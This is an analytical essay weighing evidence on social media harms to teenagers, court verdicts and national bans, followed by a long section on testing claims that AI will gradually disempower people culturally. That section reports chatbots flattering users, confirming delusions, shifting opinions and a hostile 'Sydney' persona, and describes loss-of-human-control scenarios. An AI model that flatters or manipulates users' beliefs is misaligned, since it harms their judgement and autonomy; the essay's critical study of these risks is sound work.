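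The kinds of research they cited were much more alike. Of the 355 cited articles that dealt mainly with the effects of social media, more than a third were reviews, nearly a third were surveys taken at one moment or similar studies, and only 17% used a method that could plausibly show cause and effect. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski conclude that the three bodies disagreed mainly because they interpreted and presented the evidence differently. That is probably right, though the choice of studies may have mattered a little. Studies that could show cause and effect made up 31% of the Surgeon General's articles on social media and 15% of the National Academies'. The researchers found no significant difference in methods after correcting for the number of tests, but the Surgeon General's report cited only 49 articles on social media, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

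The National Academies committee usually described the studies it cited and reported results that complicated its argument. For example, after discussing research on how laptops distract other students, it mentioned an experiment in which a laptop ban brought no benefit because some students stopped coming to class. The APA's panel gave less detail and made some plain mistakes. It wrote that infinite scroll, a feed that never ends, is particularly risky for young people because they find it harder than adults to stop. The study it cited was about self-control among Mexican-American teenagers with hostile parents or violent neighbourhoods, and did not examine social media. A fifth of the panel's academic citations were to its own members' work. The Surgeon General's report warned that online self-harm content can make self-harm seem normal, but left out its source's finding that users often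 supported one another and gave advice on stopping.

These habits help to explain why the two shorter reports sound more certain than the long one. The National Academies and the Surgeon General gave such different advice partly because they were answering different questions. The National Academies committee looked for evidence that social media had changed adolescent health across the population, while the Surgeon General looked for evidence that it was "sufficiently safe". Neither found enough. When the evidence is weak, both conclusions can be correct, and the disagreement is then about whether the people who want restrictions or the companies that sell the product have to prove their case.

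Przybylski is also a party to the dispute. A published commentary, *Why Three Studies by Vuorre and Przybylski Should Not Be Used*, objects that his work blends different groups and technologies, and that Meta helped design one of the studies. The report he and Lloyd-Hurwitz rate most highly is the one closest to his own view. Readers can check the mistaken citations for themselves, but the judgements about tone and balance are less certain because one person did most of the coding and did not audit every citation.

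### How much proof a restriction needs

Haidt and Rausch ask readers to act as a jury. In a criminal trial, jurors must be sure beyond reasonable doubt, because convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one. In a civil trial, they only have to decide which side is probably right, because neither mistake is consistently worse than the other. Haidt and Rausch want readers to apply the civil standard to the product safety question. They argue that if they are wrong, children will have waited until 16 for an account and had plenty of other ways to keep in touch, while if their critics are wrong, millions of children will suffer mental illness, self-harm or abuse that adults could have prevented.

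This argument supports an even lower standard than the one they ask for. Suppose a restriction does society 10 units of harm whether or not social media is harmful, and prevents 100 units of harm if it is. The restriction is then worth having whenever the probability that social media is harmful is above 10%. A 50% threshold would make sense only if the restriction did half as much harm as it prevented.

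The result depends on the two numbers, and critics of bans dispute both. They think a restriction does more harm than Haidt and Rausch allow. Olympia Campbell (2026), who trained as an evolutionary anthropologist, argues that isolated teenagers would lose contact with like-minded people online, and that young people would lose a source of news. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to UK Government announcing a ban on social media*, the computer scientist Hisham Al-Assam says millions of adults would have to give technology companies identity documents or face scans to prove their age. The lawyer Naomi Lott warns that children who get round a ban may be afraid to tell their parents when something goes wrong. Companies could also blame the child or the parents for the child being on a site meant for people over 16.

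To show that a ban would do little harm, Haidt and Rausch cite a British survey of people aged 16 to 24, in which 55% said life would be better if under-16s were banned from social media and 22% said it would be worse. The survey is useful evidence of regret, but everyone in it was too old to lose an account under such a ban.

Critics also doubt that bans prevent much harm. In the example above, a restriction that prevented a quarter of the harm would be worth having only if the probability of harm were above 40%. If it prevented less than a tenth, it would not be worth having even if the harm were certain. This objection is serious because most Australian children kept using the platforms in the first months of their country's age limit. A ban that many teenagers ignore would also have smaller drawbacks, because those teenagers lose little, but adults would still have to prove their age.

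Odgers objects that bans take attention away from what she sees as the real causes of distress. According to Platformer's *Why social media bans are gaining steam*, she says that bans let platforms "off the hook" and push children towards less regulated parts of the internet. She would rather tax the platforms to pay for school counsellors, drop-in centres and online mental health services. The World Happiness Report gives some support to the idea that other things matter more. Among girls in Britain and Ireland, the gap in life satisfaction between those who feel they belong at school and those who don't is four times the gap between light and heavy users of social media. But this is a correlation, and unhappiness may make girls feel that they don't belong.

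Platformer objects that Odgers says little about direct harms, such as sexual exploitation, for which the platforms are often partly responsible. Her case against bans is strongest on depression, where the evidence is disputed, and weaker on direct harms. Haidt and Rausch know of no researcher who denies that these harms affect millions of adolescents.

Much of this disagreement is about facts. Researchers can measure how far a ban reduces use, where children go instead, and how many of them lose friends. They could also check whether governments that pass bans spend less on counselling, though a tax on platforms could pay for counsellors alongside an age limit. But some of the disagreement is about values, which a larger trial or a better survey would not settle. Haidt and Rausch consider the benefits that many teenagers report irrelevant to whether a product is safe, as they would if teenagers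 praised alcohol. Someone who thinks that children have a right to take part in life online will count those benefits and want more proof before the state removes them.

### What the American juries decided

In March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles had to apply the civil standard to one person's case. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman whom the court identified as KGM, said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had made her mental health problems worse. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, settled with her before the trial, leaving Meta and Google, the owner of YouTube, as defendants.

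Section 230, a provision of American law, generally protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. KGM's lawyers therefore sued over the design of the products, including infinite scroll and videos that play automatically. According to Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case*, Judge Carolyn Kuhl told the jurors throughout the trial not to base their decision on the content KGM had seen.

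The jurors had to decide whether the companies had been negligent and whether their negligence was a "substantial factor" in harming KGM. In California, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would think contributed more than trivially to the harm. It doesn't have to be the only or main cause. On 25 March, the jury found against both companies (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). It awarded KGM $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment (Los Angeles Times, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

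The companies asked Kuhl to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and she refused in early June. She wrote that there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed KGM regardless of the content. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and Google said it would appeal too. Meta says teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app".

According to Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, Richards and colleagues analysed the research cited in American pre-trial filings against social media companies and found that lawyers had chosen studies selectively. Some of the studies were outdated, covered a narrow range of people or did not clearly specify the health problem. This doesn't show that the Los Angeles jury was wrong about KGM, because a jury also hears about the plaintiff's own life, which surveys don't cover.

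### Why one verdict does not settle the wider questions

The jury had to decide whether one person would have been better off without something that had already happened to her, the kind of question that Felton illustrated with Alice, the heart patient. Statistics about groups help only partly. In the example based on British 14-year-olds, 24% of heavy users were depressed, compared with 12% of lighter users. If social media caused that whole gap and never protected anyone from depression, half of the depressed heavy users would have been depressed anyway. The probability that social media caused any one depressed heavy user's depression would then be 50%, exactly the threshold that civil courts use.

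If heavy use raised the risk of depression by 60%, as in one of the American studies that After Babel cites, the probability that it caused a particular heavy user's depression would be 37.5%. A company could then have caused thousands of cases and still win every lawsuit decided on statistics alone. If heavy use multiplied the risk by 2.65, the figure that Haidt and Rausch give for girls, the probability would be 62% and the company would lose every such lawsuit. Neither outcome would match the share of cases it had caused. KGM faced an easier test, because she needed to show only that the companies had contributed to her problems.

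We can learn little from the verdict about the product safety question in general, because the jury would have been right to reach it whether the same features harm one user in two or one in 10,000. People who sue are also unusual, since they already believe the apps harmed them. We can learn even less about the historical trends question, because to answer it the jurors would have needed to know how many other teenagers the apps had harmed, and how those teenagers would have fared without the apps. The jurors also had to set aside the content of posts, although one of Haidt's main explanations for girls' distress is that they compare themselves with the pictures they see.

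The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found Meta liable in a case brought by state prosecutors and set a penalty of $375 million. According to Legal Reader, the jury found that Meta had misled people about how safe its platforms were for children. Although the case concerned children across the state, this finding does not establish how large the risk was, because a company can mislead the public about a large risk or a small one. Meta said after the verdict that it would appeal. By October, the total penalty for harm to children in the state had reached $942 million, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media's harms* (2026).

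No second Los Angeles jury has reached a verdict. One plaintiff settled with three of the companies and dropped her claims against Meta before a trial due in August. The next trial combined the claims of two teenagers, known as SJ and KDB, against Meta and Snap. Meta settled on 30 October and Snap on 2 November, two days before opening statements. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) notes that settling limits a company's costs and keeps its executives off the witness stand and its internal documents out of public view. When a case settles, the public does not hear the evidence that a trial would have tested.

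The largest settlement came on 26 August, several days into a federal trial in California, when Meta agreed to pay the attorneys general of nearly every state and territory. *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026) puts the sum at $17.1 billion. News reports put it at about $18 billion, of which $5 billion depends on the states reaching similar agreements with Snap, TikTok and YouTube, according to *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026). Meta also agreed to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers. The payment shows that Meta thought losing would be expensive, but it doesn't show what a jury would have concluded about the evidence. Thousands of other cases are still pending.

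### What governments decided

In 2026 the British government announced that it would bar under-16s from social media, set a minimum age of 18 for romantic and sexual AI chatbots, and restrict contact with strangers in online games and live streams. Elvira Perez Vallejos, who studies digital technology and mental health, told the Science Media Centre that the policy "leans heavily on a 'precautionary principle'", meaning that the government would act against a possible harm without waiting for proof. The government's own pilots could not show whether restrictions improve mental health, and researchers will not finish analysing the Bradford trial until months after the ban is due to start. Haidt and Rausch's reasoning supports the decision not to wait, but the critics' reasoning implies that the government should at least have found out first whether a ban reduces use.

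The criminologist Matt Williams takes a position between the two. He accepts that some kinds of social media use expose young people to serious harm, but says the evidence does not yet show that a ban on its own would reduce harm across the population. He prefers the limits on contact with strangers because they target a specific danger. Sam Jones of the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health is more in favour of action. He says that paediatricians are seeing growing numbers of children with problems linked to online activity, and that the harms of being online outweigh the benefits overall. Clinic cases are good evidence that some children are being harmed, but they can't show how common the harm is, because children who are doing well online don't come in.

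France, Denmark, Spain, Norway, Austria, Slovenia, Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia have also adopted or are preparing restrictions, typically for children under 15 or 16. Campbell argues that the case for bans rests heavily on Haidt's claims that distress rose in many countries as smartphones spread and that the evidence is consistent enough to justify acting before scientists agree. Haidt has met leaders from Britain, France, Indonesia and the European Union to discuss bans. Many parents already wanted restrictions, so the meetings don't show that he changed the leaders' minds. In a 2025 Pew survey, 44% of American parents named social media as the single most harmful influence on teenagers' mental health.

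Governments could still learn from laws they passed without proof. Williams asks them to measure children's use and wellbeing before a ban begins, to publish in advance how they will judge it, and to make companies share their data. He also wants them to track whether children move to less visible services. Claire Haworth, a behavioural geneticist, adds that a ban will affect teenagers who lose their accounts differently from younger children who never had one, so disappointing first-year results would not show that the policy had failed for the younger children.

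## Attempts to test claims that AI will erode human culture and judgement

Britain plans a minimum age for romantic and sexual chatbots to protect individual users. Some writers worry that AI will also harm whole societies. Their hypothesis, gradual disempowerment, is that people will lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces them. Applied to culture, this is a claim of diffuse harm much like Putnam's and Haidt's, except that researchers can start testing it while the technology is still spreading.

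### How people might lose influence over culture

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) uses "culture" broadly, for beliefs, practices, values, art and media. It describes culture as a kind of evolution, in which ideas and habits compete and the ones people copy survive. Until now, ideas have needed people to hold them and pass them on. A recipe or a good way of settling quarrels spread partly because it helped those who adopted it. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their community lost out to others. Kulveit and colleagues admit this protection was far from perfect, but think it limited how harmful a culture could become.

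Printing presses and cameras changed how culture spread, but people still had to make and want it. AI systems can write songs and essays, choose which ones to recommend and discuss them with other AI systems. Some ideas might then survive because AI systems can easily process and reproduce them, whether or not they benefit people. Text written by AI also ends up in the training data of later models. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and models from other companies later slipped into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues think Sydney itself did little harm, but see it as an early case of a pattern that spreads because machines reproduce it easily.

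Another worry is how fast AI could change culture. Companies already test many versions of a web page to see which one holds attention, and AI could do the same with stories and political arguments. Societies took years to grow wary of spam email and online propaganda, and they might not have years to adapt to what AI produces.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of lost influence. In relative disempowerment, human culture may flourish while people lose the ability to steer culture as a whole. They compare this to Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures have little influence in the countries where they live. In absolute disempowerment, people no longer understand the culture around them or benefit from it. The distinction makes the claim harder to test, because more art, more choice and higher satisfaction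 are compatible with relative disempowerment.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the change by measuring the share of widely consumed content that people create, the number and depth of relationships between people and AI, and changes in how culture is passed on. They concede that "we lack external reference points" for judging how well many of these systems serve people. The first two measures track exposure, as the share of homes with a television did. Suppose AI writes 10% of the popular songs in one country and 60% in another. People may have more influence over music in the second country if they request songs to their own taste, while listeners in the first hear whatever a recommendation system plays.

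Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, combines similar measures into one index:

I = w₁P + w₂S + w₃R + w₄D

The index is a weighted average of four scores. P is the share of widely consumed works that people mainly create, S is the share of decisions about distribution that people make, R reflects how much people interact with other people rather than with AI, and D is the diversity of AI output compared with human output. The weights add up to one, and citizens' assemblies in each country would help to set them. With equal weights, a country that scores 0.4, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.7 has an index of 0.55. If its assembly puts half the weight on human contact and splits the rest equally, the index is 0.67. If it puts half on distribution instead, the index is 0.43. An index with fixed weights could show a change within one country, but not which of two countries had lost more. It also can't show whether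 people's values had shifted in a direction they would once have rejected, which is the harm Sahoo fears most.

### Whether people would notice and resist

In August 2026 the fullest critique of these scenarios was Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), from the Czech Academy of Sciences. It argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback in which each loss of influence leads to the next, and leave out feedback that pushes the other way, such as resistance to new technology. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters struck in 2023 partly over AI, and activists have tried to slow AI development with hunger strikes and by poisoning training data.

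Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI very differently. Individuals may diverge too. Some will grow attached to AI companions and defend them, while others will feel that AI threatens their freedom and push back. The two groups may become political enemies. He calls it a "social singularity" when the mere expectation of powerful AI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect its development. A warning that AI will disempower people could therefore prevent that from happening.

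Kulveit and colleagues had already considered whether people would notice and coordinate, and they answered that pressures in one part of society spill into the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and on shaping opinion, and a state that hands out the wealth AI produces gains power over the citizens who depend on it. They also expect unions to lose leverage as employers find AI alternatives. This is a reason to doubt Jedlička's precedents, since the screenwriters could strike effectively only because studios still needed them. Resistance could still succeed, though, because people could win lasting restrictions while they have that leverage. Jedlička is also a little unfair to describe the public in these scenarios as passive. Kulveit and colleagues discuss oversight laws, taxes on AI revenue and norms against overly autonomous AI, but expect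 most such limits to be stopgaps because countries and companies will gain by evading them.

The two accounts are hard to tell apart with evidence. Jedlička allows that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupts it, so ten quiet years of declining influence would fit both accounts. He also says he has not turned his mechanisms into a procedure for building scenarios, and he gives no estimate of how much resistance to expect or when.

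Sahoo's argument makes the claim even harder to test. He argues that people notice when they lose a job or when their votes stop mattering, but that cultural loss is "self-concealing" because culture shapes the preferences people would use to judge it. If so, a survey finding that everyone is content would not be evidence either way. But if protest counts as a sign of harm and contentment as a sign of deeper harm, no survey result could count against him. Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing people AI has influenced with people it has not yet influenced, if they can still find any.

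### Social media as a precedent

Sahoo says the danger is "not a speculative future". He writes that social media recommendation algorithms have already shown that machine selection can "radicalise political discourse, shift electoral outcomes, and erode institutional trust" across a society. His only citation for this is a 2014 work by the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie, published before nearly all the trials and rollout studies described in earlier sections.

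Those studies don't support such confidence. In the large trial before the 2020 American election, people who left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks were no less polarised than others, were about as likely to vote and had much the same view of whether the election was legitimate. The estimates were precise and close to zero. The smaller 2018 trial found that leaving Facebook made people's political views less polarised. Neither trial could measure how the platforms affected everyone over a decade, so Sahoo may still be right, but he treats an open question as settled. The dispute over teenagers doesn't support his confidence either, because the two sides interpret a correlation from the same surveys in opposite ways.

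*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the same precedent more carefully. It cites trials, observational studies and simulations in which recommendation systems kept users among opinions they agreed with, as well as others that found the opposite, and notes that systematic reviews have been inconclusive.

Television would be a better-documented precedent, but it gives less support to Kulveit and colleagues' view that damage to culture will spread to the state. In the Javanese villages Olken studied, television weakened social life without making local government measurably worse.

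### What people say to Claude

The largest attempt to measure lost influence, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and their two co-authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The researchers count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions go against her values. If she were deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest, a chatbot could mislead her about what lives there, talk her out of caring about it, or draft a public comment that misstates her view. Transcripts rarely reveal what a person values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment by looking for conversations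 that could lead to one of these outcomes. For example, they rate the potential for false beliefs as severe when a chatbot confirms a user's delusion or makes up information.

Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%). The team calculates that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. These figures count conversations, not people, so one troubled user who returns every hour could account for many.

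Rates this low depend heavily on the accuracy of the classifier, which was another Claude model. If only 700 conversations were really severe and the model wrongly flagged three in every 10,000 of the others, it would add about 450 false cases and report nearly the same rate as the study did. In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of the human one. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of "none", "mild" and "moderate".

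The team also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had cancelled subscriptions or ended relationships because of it. In 0.018%, users had acted in ways they seemed to regret, typically by sending a message the chatbot had written. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably lower bounds, because people who regret something may not return to tell the chatbot. But the study has no comparison group, and people also send messages they regret after talking to a friend. It helps with the product safety question by showing that some conversations go badly, but it doesn't show how much worse they go than the alternative.

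The team's evidence on change over time is weaker. Ordinary conversations are deleted after a while, so the team used more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, especially after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released new models. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't explain all of it. Sharma and colleagues don't know the cause. People may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or the people who leave ratings may have changed. The mix of rated conversations can also affect the share. For example, if users rate 1,000 conversations, 500 of them to complain about errors, and 20 of the others are flagged, the flagged share is 2%. If better models cut the complaints to 200 and the same 20 conversations are flagged, the share rises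 to 2.9%.

Users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations with disempowering potential, which suggests that training models to please people could make the problem worse. The team tested this on 360 invented prompts designed to provoke bad answers, and found that selecting the answers Anthropic's own training signal scored highest had little effect on how often answers were disempowering.

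Other writers have already overstated these findings. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, says the team describes a "crisis", though the team stresses that severe cases are rare. Komissarov, who teaches courses on using AI, noticed after reading the study that his own list of skills resembled its categories. He calls the match a form of independent corroboration, but admits that he may have rationalised it afterwards. The similarity suggests that the dangers are recognisable, but it can't show how many people are harmed.

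### Whether chatbots narrow what their users think about

Qiu and colleagues test a more specific mechanism. AI models learn opinions from people and repeat them to other people, who treat the answers as independent evidence even though they partly reflect their own views. Users' beliefs and the model's answers may then both become more confident without any new information. Qiu and colleagues call the end state lock-in, where one set of beliefs dominates and becomes very hard to dislodge.

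The model of this feedback has N participants, one AI and N − 1 users, who all try to estimate the same quantity from their own noisy observations. The AI gives each user's opinion a weight λ₁, and each user gives the AI's opinion a weight λ₂. Evidence that travels from the AI to the users and back returns multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. With 100 users and both weights at 0.09, the multiplier is 0.81, so the repeated evidence fades and the group eventually finds the truth. With both weights at 0.11, the multiplier is 1.21, so the repeated evidence grows every round until it overwhelms new observations and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer.

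Qiu and colleagues call this a fairly weak condition, because small amounts of trust are enough when there are many users. But if the AI simply averages its 100 users, each gets a weight of 1/100, the multiplier equals λ₂, and lock-in requires people to trust the AI more than themselves. The model also leaves out conversations between users, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and other independent sources of knowledge work against lock-in.

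Their simulation shows that the mechanism can work in principle. They gave 100 copies of a small language model opinions taken from a debating forum and told them to consult an authority that was secretly summarising their own views. After 200 rounds, opinions on all four topics had gathered near one extreme. But the simulated people were language models instructed to trust the authority, so the result is weak evidence of how real people would behave.

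For evidence on real people, the study used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT through another website over about a year. It sorted the ideas in users' messages into a tree of related concepts and scored their diversity from 0, when all the ideas are identical, to 1, when they are unrelated. It focused mainly on messages about morality, politics and religion. If users are absorbing the model's opinions, diversity should fall over time, and fall faster whenever the company switches to a version trained on newer human data.

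| Test on messages about morality, politics and religion | Result | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| Trend among GPT-4 users | Diversity fell | Yes |
| Trend among GPT-3.5 users | Diversity rose | Yes |
| Change in trend at each of three version switches | Turned downward each time | Yes |
| Change within individual heavy users after switches | Diversity fell | No (p = 0.07) |

The third row comes from a regression kink design, which is similar to the method Barnes and colleagues used in Australia but looks for a bend in a line instead of a jump. If diversity was falling by 0.01 a month before a switch and by 0.03 a month after it, the switch may have caused the extra 0.02, as long as nothing else affecting diversity changed pace on that date. Rival companies' releases did not coincide with these switches, which removes one alternative explanation. Repeating the kink test with other measures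 of diversity also gave declines, but only two of the six were significant.

Besides having different training data, a new model version may refuse different requests or do better at different tasks, and people may then ask it different things. The range of messages could therefore narrow without any change in what users believe. The method can also mistake a gradual curve in the trend for a bend at the date of the switch. Qiu and colleagues could check for this by testing dates on which no switch happened. They say they are not certain why diversity dropped, and they call the evidence early-stage. The study tries to answer the historical trends question, but it covers only one website over a single year, and its most direct prediction failed among GPT-3.5 users.

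### Chatbot words in human speech

Qiu and colleagues mention one finding about human speech as a possible early sign of lock-in. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Hiromu Yakura and colleagues analysed about 740,000 hours of speech from 360,445 academic talks on YouTube and 771,591 podcast episodes. They found that speakers' use of words that ChatGPT uses much more often than people do, such as "delve" and "meticulous", rose abruptly after its release in late 2022.

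This is the best evidence so far that AI has changed something across a whole population. Recordings from before ChatGPT's release provide a baseline that doesn't depend on memory. The prediction is also specific, since a general change in fashion wouldn't be expected to favour the words that one chatbot tends to use. Some speakers may have read out scripts that ChatGPT wrote, in which case it changed their scripts and not how they talk. That objection applies more to lectures than to podcasts, where people mostly talk without a script.

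However, the effect is on vocabulary, and a person who says "delve" may have the same opinions as before. The effect may also be small in absolute terms. If a word goes from two uses per million words to three, its use has risen by half, but a listener would hear only one extra use in about a hundred hours of speech. Yakura and colleagues answer a version of the historical trends question for language, but leave open whether beliefs spread the same way.

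### Randomised trials of chatbot use

Trials have tested whether chatbots make their users lonelier. *Investigating affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports one that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab. It assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks, by text or with one of two voices, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. Those who used it most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. This does not prove that heavy use harmed them, because the researchers assigned the kind of use and not the amount. Lonely people may have talked to it more, and surveys of social media have the same problem of reverse causation. The trial also had no comparison group that went without the chatbot.

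Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing companionship itself in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In trials with 3,532 participants, they randomly assigned people to versions of a model altered to seek a relationship with users to varying degrees. A month of regular use brought no clear benefit to people's psychological or social health, though some came to want the chatbot more. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had British participants discuss their health, career or relationships with a chatbot for 20 minutes. Later, 75% said they had followed its advice, but after two to three weeks the group was no better off than people who had chatted about hobbies. These trials suggest that people readily defer to AI on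 personal matters, but they don't show that deferring harms them.

The evidence on judgement is more worrying. In *Co-writing with opinionated language models affects users' views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had secretly set to favour one side. The assistant shifted both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot were less willing to make amends. Both experiments measured attitudes soon afterwards, so the effects could fade within days.

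Two trials tested whether people can still do a task after AI has helped them with it. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students without one, but scored 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of that loss. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar tool. Those who had AI help averaged 50% on a test of what they had learned, and the rest averaged 67%.

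These are good answers to the product safety question, and random assignment rules out the possibility that weaker students simply rely on AI more. The answer also depends on design, because the same model harmed learning in one form but not in another. It's less clear that losing a skill means losing influence. Sharma and colleagues point out that sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars have GPS, and argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, judge for themselves or act on their values. By that standard, losing the ability to check an argument matters much more than forgetting a programming tool.

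### Better data and fewer people to compare

AI is spreading faster than television or smartphones did. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users less than three years after its release, according to a figure from the head of OpenAI that Sharma and colleagues quote. People who have never used a chatbot still read emails, articles and school materials that AI helped to write, so they are exposed too, only less. Survey respondents can also ask a chatbot to fill in their answers, which could make opinions seem to converge when nobody has changed their mind.

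In other ways AI is much easier to study. Haidt and his critics have argued for years over how well teenagers remember their hours online, whereas a chatbot company has a record of every message. However, Sharma and colleagues could examine only single conversations rather than follow the same person over months. Model releases also have exact dates, and governments occasionally create natural experiments, as Italy did when its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023. That is long enough to study effects on work or homework but probably too short to study effects on values.

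Companies could go further and run randomised trials, which Qiu and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues both call for. With 1,000 people in each group, a trial has a margin of error of about ±0.09 standard deviations. With a million in each group, the margin is about ±0.003, so a company could detect effects too small for outside researchers to detect. But Meta ended Project Mercury after an unwelcome first result, which is a reason not to rely on companies alone. Qiu and colleagues suggest that outsiders could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers, though few people would install one.

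Even an enormous trial that randomized individuals would mostly measure Felton's local effect, while gradual disempowerment is about the global effect. In the case Qiu and colleagues describe, users in the control group would still talk to a model that had learned from everyone else. To test this feedback loop, a company would have to train two models, one with recent user conversations and one without, and assign each to whole schools, towns or countries.

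### Results that would count against the claim

Supporters of the gradual disempowerment claim could commit themselves now to results that would weaken it:

- If towns that use a model trained on recent conversations hold opinions as varied as towns that use the other model, the loop between users and AI is not narrowing what people think.
- If words such as "delve" fade from speech once newer models stop favouring them, chatbots set passing fashions and do not lock culture in.
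- If human-made work gains audiences, or restrictions on AI tighten and hold while AI takes over more of the economy, then Jedlička is right that societies push back, and Kulveit and colleagues are wrong to expect each loss to speed up the next.
- If places where AI produces most of the culture keep governments as responsive as those of similar places where it produces little, damage to culture does not spread to the state as they predict.
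- If people who spend six months without AI want the same things from their culture as before, Sahoo's claim that they cannot see what they have lost becomes much less plausible.

Each of these claims needs a size and a date before it can be proved wrong. Kulveit and colleagues give neither, which is understandable in a paper meant as a warning, but it means that no number of uneventful years could disprove their account. Sahoo comes closer by proposing that regulators step in whenever one of his four scores falls by more than a set number of points within 12 months, but he has not specified that number.
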